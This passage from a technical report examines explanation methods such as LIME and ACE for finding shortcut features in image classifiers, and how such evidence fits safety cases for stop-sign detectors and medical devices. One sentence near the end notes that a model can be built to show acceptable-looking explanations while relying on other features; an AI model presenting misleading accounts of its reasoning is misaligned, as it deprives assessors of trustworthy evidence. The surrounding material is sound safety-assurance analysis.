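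The researchers also tested the method on CIFAR-10. They kept only the 20% of a training image's pixels that the map ranked highest, replaced the rest with the dataset's mean, and trained the network on the result for one more step. The loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average. When they kept a random 20% instead, it rose by 0.083. The maps therefore identify training pixels that matter for a particular prediction.

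The method requires the training images and the network's weights, which a vendor may not release. Someone who has the training images can also run LIME on them. Here, a LIME map of almost any training sheep should highlight the square, as long as the replacement colour isn't red. Adebayo and colleagues also advise computing attributions on images that contain the suspected signal, for the class it accompanies. The nearest equivalent for unsuspected signals is to sample training images from every class, in addition to inspecting test images or mistakes.

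Another approach is to look for concepts that would correct a mistake if the user added them to a misclassified image's activations or removed them. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) uses this approach. In one experiment, every training image of a dog had snow, so the classifier made mistakes on dogs without snow. Snow was among the top three concepts for almost all of the misclassified images. The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 classifiers that had learned different shortcuts, and in most cases the method identified the shortcut for more than 90% of the misclassified test images. The concepts come from a prepared list, so the method can reveal a shortcut nobody suspected only if the relevant concept is on the list.

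### Signals with no location

Some shortcuts, like the sepia tone in Ribeiro and colleagues' "retro" example, are present everywhere in the image, so a map cannot mark them in any particular place. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes a detector of AI-generated images whose area under the precision-recall curve was 0.9999 (1 is perfect) on a carefully separated test set. The detector was distinguishing WebP files from JPEG files. Re-encoding only one class moved the shortcut instead of removing it, so both classes needed the same encoding.

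The study also compared 17 kinds of map on a corrected detector. Twelve beat a random map on edited images, and eight did on fully generated ones. When the researchers changed what replaced the hidden regions, the superpixel methods went from having an advantage to having a disadvantage. The researchers recommend their combined map for locating edits but say they do not recommend it as an explanation.

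Ordinary photographs also contain traces of how people took and processed them. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found that these traces correlate with what the photographs show. In a large collection of captioned images from the web, for example, pictures of football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. In ImageNet, the link between a photograph's class and its JPEG settings is weak. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a complete one, is 0.047 for the common version with 1,000 classes and 0.067 for the larger version.

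To test stronger links between compression and class, the researchers assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings. They compressed each training image with its class's setting with probability $p$, and with a random setting otherwise. As $p$ rose, the networks became more sensitive to compression. Strong links reduced their accuracy on the original test images, but accuracy rose on test images compressed by the same rule as the training images. A developer who randomly split such data into training and test sets would therefore see the shortcut as an improvement. The networks also became more sensitive to other traces, such as those of resizing, which the researchers had not linked to the classes.

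LIME would probably miss a shortcut like this. The traces are in every superpixel, so if a few visible patches are enough for the network to classify the image, the coefficients shrink towards zero, as they do for snow spread over many patches. ACE alters the traces when it stretches the pieces, and a reviewer could not see the traces anyway.

A practical alternative is to apply a standard set of changes to the whole image, whether or not the user suspects any of them matter. The user can re-encode the test images at several JPEG qualities, resize them and back, blur or sharpen them slightly, and shift their colours. If predictions for one class change much more than those for the others, that class is worth investigating. This test needs only the classifier's outputs. With access to the activations, the user can also compress the same photographs in two ways and compute a CAV by training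 a linear classifier to tell the two versions apart, which avoids segmentation. Stojnić and colleagues trained similar linear classifiers to predict compression and camera settings. They measured the effect on class predictions separately, because a network can represent a trace of processing without using it to predict the class.

### Measuring how often reviewers miss a shortcut

Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before analysing the real classifier, developers train others that are certain to use a known feature and check that the planned explanation method highlights it. Given how people performed in the user study, it makes sense to include the reviewers in this test, mix in some sound classifiers, and not tell them which are which.

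Suppose that reviewers flag 12 of 20 classifiers with planted shortcuts and 5 of 20 sound ones. Their detection rate is 0.60 and their false-alarm rate is 0.25. If there was a 20% chance that the real classifier had a comparable shortcut, the chance after a review that flags nothing is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.40}{0.2 \times 0.40 + 0.8 \times 0.75} \approx 0.12$$

If the reviewers flag the classifier, the chance rises to about 0.38, which is enough to justify an intervention test but not to reject the classifier outright.

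With only 20 planted shortcuts, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 0.36 to 0.81. The estimate also applies only to shortcuts like the planted ones, so a dry run that plants only tags doesn't measure how well reviewers find other kinds. The dry run should therefore include some faint signals, some that are absent from the test images, and some that cover the whole picture.

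## Explanations as evidence in the safety verification of vision systems

The results of a shortcut check usually matter as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A widely quoted definition in *Safe AI* (2022) adds that the case must be compelling, comprehensible and valid.

A safety argument starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. *The missing link* (2021), which deals with perception in automated driving, recommends that the upper steps be deductive, so that the main claim must be true if the smaller ones are. Only the lowest claims should involve generalising from samples. A LIME map or an ACE concept list is evidence from a sample, so it belongs at this lowest level.

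### The safety case for a stop-sign detector

The main specification for AI in cars is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for the British standards body BSI, works through the example of a detector that draws boxes around traffic signs in video frames and names each sign. Its safety requirements include finding a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres, and placing the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

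Hawkins sets a measurable target for a road sign detector, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which accounts for missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes. The detector must also reach this target in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and when a sign is damaged or partly hidden. The training and internal test data come from about 52,000 images of German roads. People who took no part in development assemble a separate verification set. The chosen model's score stays above 0.90 until artificial haze reaches a level of 0.5. None of these steps uses an explanation method.

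Suppose nearly all the stop signs in the images stand beside a white stop line, and the detector has learned to respond to the line. If the verification set has the same lines, the detector can reach 0.90 and still miss signs where the line has worn away. Responding to the line is an unintended property, and one of the ISO/PAS 8800 requirements that Hawkins lists is that verification must provide confidence in "the absence of unintended functionality and properties".

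A shortcut check would therefore support the assumption that the test result holds on other roads, but it would provide no evidence for the figure of 0.90 itself.

LIME has to be adapted for a detector, because it explains a single number and a detector returns a list of boxes. One option is to explain the highest stop-sign confidence among the boxes that overlap the original one. The safety case should record this choice along with the other settings.

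### How much weight LIME and ACE can bear

Both methods are most useful for finding hazards during development. If an explanation highlights a stop line, a developer can erase the line from a few hundred frames and count how many signs the detector then misses. The explanation may be misleading, but the check takes little time. If it confirms that the detector relies on the line, the developers can collect better training data and keep the edited frames as a permanent test.

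ACE can help at this stage even when its scores are unreliable, because its clusters show what the images of a class have in common. In the plant-disease audit by Amara and colleagues, the clusters showed a purple background behind the apple scab leaves, which was worth correcting whether or not the classifier used it.

The claim that a classifier uses appropriate features is much harder to support. People often fail to notice a shortcut they don't expect, and a map can't show a feature that is missing from the image. Even if ACE gave a high score to a cluster of red octagons, the detector could respond more strongly to the line. Intervention tests can provide substantial evidence for this claim, and developers can use the maps and concept lists to document why they tested those features.

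After an incident, investigators want to know why the system failed on one particular image. ACE describes a whole class, so it can only suggest possible causes. LIME explains single images, but many dangerous failures are missed detections, which are harder to explain with it. If the detector gave a stop sign a confidence of 0.02, hiding a superpixel can hardly lower that, so any positive coefficients will be tiny. The investigator should look at the negative coefficients, which might point to a sticker on the sign. LIME only hides what is already in the image, so it can't reveal that the detector missed the sign because there was no stop line. To test for that, the investigator has to paint a line into the frame and run the detector again.

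### Road vehicles

ISO released the first edition of ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 and lists it as the published edition. It covers AI in the safety-related electronics of mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. Because applications vary widely and the technology changes quickly, it focuses on principles for building a safety argument for each project and omits detailed product requirements.

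Explanations appear in an informative annex on design and development measures, which offers guidance but sets no requirements. In ISO's draft of August 2024, this annex has short sections headed "Verifying feature selection" and "Attention or saliency maps" (saliency map is another name for a feature attribution map). They are listed with other training measures, including data augmentation and confidence calibration. This suggests that attribution maps are one optional measure among many.

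ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards caused by a function that is inadequate for some situation, even though nothing has broken. A detector that relies on stop lines could cause such a hazard. ISO/PAS 8800 extends this standard to AI.

*Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, describes a six-stage method for building safety cases for machine learning, with reusable patterns of argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking. The paper treats explainability as particularly important to safety arguments, but the detector's models don't explain their outputs, so developers can evidently complete an AMLAS safety case without such explanations.

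In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) examined what these documents imply for explanations. They derived 19 criteria for evidence at seven stages of a system's life from AMLAS, ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 21448 and the general vehicle-safety standard ISO 26262. They then judged whether the type of output a method produces could in principle meet each criterion, regardless of how well the method is applied.

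| Method | Meets | Partly meets | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

A structural causal model is a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which. It does well because ISO/PAS 8800 describes a failure as a chain in which a triggering condition exposes a weakness, the weakness causes an error, and the error spreads through the system. A ranked list of features can't represent such a chain. Priyadershi and colleagues conclude that causal methods are necessary for identifying hazards, managing data and investigating incidents. They accept SHAP for defining safety requirements and for verification. They didn't score LIME or ACE, but both would probably score much like SHAP because they also produce ranked lists. ACE might do somewhat better on data management because its clusters describe the images of a whole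 class.

These scores depend on a strict reading of the standards. Priyadershi and colleagues take "causal" to mean evidence about what happens when someone intervenes, and they acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. They also did the scoring themselves. LIME fits poorly into their division between causal and correlational methods, because it changes the image and measures the result. Its coefficients therefore estimate real effects on the classifier's output, but not on the vehicle's behaviour.

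The rubric also ignores whether the output is correct, and a small experiment shows how much that matters. Priyadershi and colleagues took 1,996 real driving clips, applied seven disturbances such as fog, blur and extra brightness, and recorded how far a driving model's planned path changed. The causal graph they fitted linked only three of the seven disturbances to the path, or four with a less strict threshold. SHAP ranked the true disturbance among its top five features in 52.9% of the silent failures they examined, in which the path changed but the model's stated reasoning didn't. In one of these, extra brightness shifted the path by about 32 metres, and SHAP ranked brightness eighth. (The SHAP values came from a separate model that explained only about 12% of the variation in the path, so the fault may lie there.)

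Comparing the disturbed clips with the originals revealed an effect for all seven disturbances, which is more than either of the other methods found. This comparison is an intervention test because Priyadershi and colleagues applied the disturbances themselves, although they class it as correlational.

### Medical devices

Staff at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have proposed a scorecard for each method used to explain medical AI (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Explainability*). The proposal is a research paper, not FDA guidance. Each scorecard would describe the method, its intended users and its known failures, and rate it on four criteria.

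| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | how similar the explanation stays when the input changes slightly |
| Plausibility | how well the explanation matches what an expert would mark |
| Fidelity | how well it matches the model's internal workings (faithfulness) |
| Usefulness | how much it improves the user's performance |

They tried the scheme on a detector of breast lesions, using 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion in a known position. They produced the maps with two attribution methods, Eigen CAM and Ablation CAM. When they varied the simulated radiation dose or rotated the image, the maps changed noticeably while the detector's accuracy stayed stable. The dose result is more worrying, because one of the rotations was 50 degrees, which is a large change to the image.

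Ablation CAM scored much higher for plausibility because its maps matched the lesions better. Plausibility can mislead anyone looking for shortcuts, because a faithful map of a detector that relies on a hospital tag would score badly. The fidelity check therefore has to come first. If a map is faithful, a low plausibility score is a reason to investigate the detector.

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) convened a group of regulators, clinicians and data scientists. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports the group's recommendations, which are not MHRA rules. The group advises developers to compare several models, to prefer a simple model if it performs about as well as a complex one, and to have clinicians judge whether the most influential features make sense for the intended use. It also recommends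 training users to know when to disregard the system.

The regulators in the group cared more about global explanations than about explanations of individual decisions. For individual cases, their main concern was whether clinicians could use the explanations safely. This suggests that a concept list for a whole class, if it were reliable, would interest a regulator more than a set of LIME maps.

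The group's own example used a table of patient data, not images. A neural network predicted the risk of a heart attack from 22 variables such as age and smoking, and the data scientists ran LIME 20 times for each of two patients because LIME's results vary between runs. Twenty runs is a sensible minimum, since averaging them divides the random error by $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. For an image, the user would also have to vary how the image is divided into superpixels and what replaces the hidden ones.

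In a later comparison with clinicians' reasoning, the researchers ran LIME ten times per patient and counted any feature that reached the top three in at least one run. An auditor should avoid this rule because more features qualify when there are more runs or the runs vary more, which makes an unstable explanation more likely to match the clinicians' reasoning.

### Checking pedestrian detectors with named concepts

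Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, used concepts to check the requirement that heads and limbs belong to a person. If a detector's activations indicate an arm but the detector reports no person there, it has probably missed somebody who is partly hidden. KI Absicherung, a German research project on safe AI for automated driving, partly funded the work.

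Instead of using ACE, Schwalbe and colleagues chose five body parts (eye, arm, wrist, leg and ankle) and trained a small linear model for each on labelled images. Each model uses the activations of one layer to estimate how likely the body part is to be at each position in the image. They left the detector unchanged.

Let $a$ be the estimate that a pixel shows some body part, and $b$ the detector's confidence that the pixel belongs to a person. In one version of the method, the truth of "if body part, then person" is $1 - a + ab$, and the alarm is what remains:

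$$M = 1 - (1 - a + ab) = a(1-b)$$

For an arm with $a = 0.9$ where the detector has almost no confidence that a person is present ($b = 0.1$), the alarm is 0.81. If the detector has found the person with $b = 0.95$, the alarm is 0.045. To judge a whole image, the method averages the alarm over windows of 33 by 33 pixels and takes the highest average.

The tests used two existing detectors and photographs from COCO, a large public collection. The results below are for the version above, with calibrated estimates.

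| | Mask R-CNN | EfficientDet D1 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for finding missed pixels | 0.834 | 0.847 |
| AUC for finding images with a missed person | 0.632 | 0.696 |
| Best F1 score for images | 0.465 | 0.753 |

Schwalbe and colleagues conclude that a single rule can uncover a substantial share of detection errors. For whole images, the evidence is weaker than it looks. They count 27.7% of the images as faulty, so flagging every image would give an F1 score of 0.43, close to the 0.465 for Mask R-CNN. EfficientDet's other reported scores suggest that about 58% of its images were faulty. If so, flagging every image would give an F1 score of about 0.74, and the reported precision of 0.60 at a recall of 0.98 is barely better than flagging every image.

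The method looks more useful for choosing images to inspect. On EfficientDet, it could find a tenth of the faulty images while keeping at least 95% of its alarms correct. The images with the lowest rule scores also revealed specific weaknesses. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly covered. Mask R-CNN sometimes drew too small a box when an object visually cut a person in two, and it seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets. An engineer can turn each of these weaknesses into a test or new training images.

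A second rule, that a person should have a body part, comes closer to checking for shortcuts. A detector that reports a person because it sees a zebra crossing would break this rule whenever the crossing is empty. The rule ranked false detections well, with AUCs of 0.930 and 0.985. But false detections were so rare that the best F1 scores were only 0.25 and 0.08. An engineer would therefore have to accept many false alarms or miss most of the errors.

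Named concepts are more useful than ACE's clusters when a safety case has to support a specific requirement, because the user knows what each concept should mean and can measure how well the activations represent it. In Mask R-CNN, the overlap between the estimated and labelled regions ranged from 0.18 for wrists to 0.44 for eyes, so the rule will often miss a wrist. *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (2021) lists further checks, such as whether a network represents legs and arms in similar ways. ACE could help a person choose which concepts to label, but the person would still have to define and test them.

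### How many maps someone would have to read

A safety case can argue that the developers have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, or that the probability of a dangerous output is below a numerical target. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) treats these as separate arguments and notes that existing arguments for numerical targets rely mainly on statistical testing. Looking for shortcuts and correcting them fits the first argument well, but reading explanation maps provides very little evidence that a classifier meets a numerical target.

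If a share $p$ of all predictions relied on a shortcut, a reviewer who never missed it would find none in $n$ randomly chosen maps with probability $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a review of 60 maps finds no shortcut, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of predictions that rely on one is 4.9%, so the classifier could still rely on a shortcut in about one prediction in twenty. If one map shows a shortcut, the limit rises to 7.7%.

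Reviewers miss some of the shortcuts that the maps show, so each limit has to be divided by the fraction they notice, which is 0.6 in the invented dry run.

| Maps read, none showing a shortcut | Limit if the reviewer misses nothing | Limit if the reviewer notices 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.17% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.017% |

Verifying a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 maps, even with a perfect reviewer. Lindl and colleagues needed 4.4 seconds per run, and at that speed a graphics card could compute the maps in about 37 hours. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each map would need 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. A program can compare 30,000 predictions with their labels in minutes, which is one reason why numerical targets are checked by testing.

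The right-hand column is still too optimistic, because it assumes that the reviewer has an independent 60% chance of noticing the shortcut in each map. Someone who doesn't realise that a stop line is a problem will overlook it however many maps they read. The limit also applies only to images like those in the sample, so sixty maps from German roads provide no limit for British ones. It is a limit on reliance on a shortcut, not on the error rate.

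The calculation applies only to results that show no shortcut. A single map that shows one is enough to refute the claim that the classifier uses only appropriate features, provided an intervention test confirms the shortcut.

### Useful support or false confidence

Priyadershi and colleagues defend attribution methods as supporting evidence. They argue that a method that can't provide the causal evidence a safety case needs can still help investigators identify possible triggering conditions and decide where to look first, as long as nobody treats its output as the main evidence. Alattal and colleagues, the MHRA group, are more enthusiastic. They call explanation methods crucial for deploying medical AI safely, and they took the agreement between LIME's top features and clinicians' reasoning as a sign that the model might meet safety requirements, subject to further validation.

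The opposing view is that explanations make people more confident than the evidence justifies. The MHRA group's work also contains some support for this. In a pilot study, eight clinicians diagnosed ten patients, then saw the network's prediction, its confidence and the explanation. In five of the six cases where they had disagreed with the network, they changed their diagnosis to match it. This improved their accuracy overall, but in one case they changed a correct diagnosis of high risk to the network's wrong one. The study had no group that saw predictions without explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations contributed.

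In one of the two cases from the workshops, the network predicted with 97% confidence that a low-risk patient was at high risk. LIME attributed the prediction to the patient's age, weight and history of heart, kidney and stroke problems, which the group considered clinically valid reasons. A reviewer who accepts a model because its reasons look sensible would have accepted this wrong prediction too.

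People who assess safety cases usually see only the explanation maps that the developer chose to include. A developer can also build a model that produces acceptable-looking explanations while relying on features other than those shown.

The objection is strong against using clean maps as reassurance but much weaker against using maps to find faults, because an intervention test will expose a false lead. To reflect this difference in a safety case, the developers can write down, before they run LIME or ACE, which results would count against the classifier. They can choose the images at random and include every map, along with the settings and the reviewers' detection rate from a dry run. They should also do the same amount of testing however good the maps look.

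The claim "The detector recognises stop signs by their appearance" is far too broad for a set of maps to support. A defensible claim would be that two reviewers found no LIME map that highlighted a region outside the sign in 300 randomly chosen frames, and that erasing the stop line from 400 other frames changed the detection rate by less than one percentage point. An assessor can check both findings, and the second is better evidence about stop lines.
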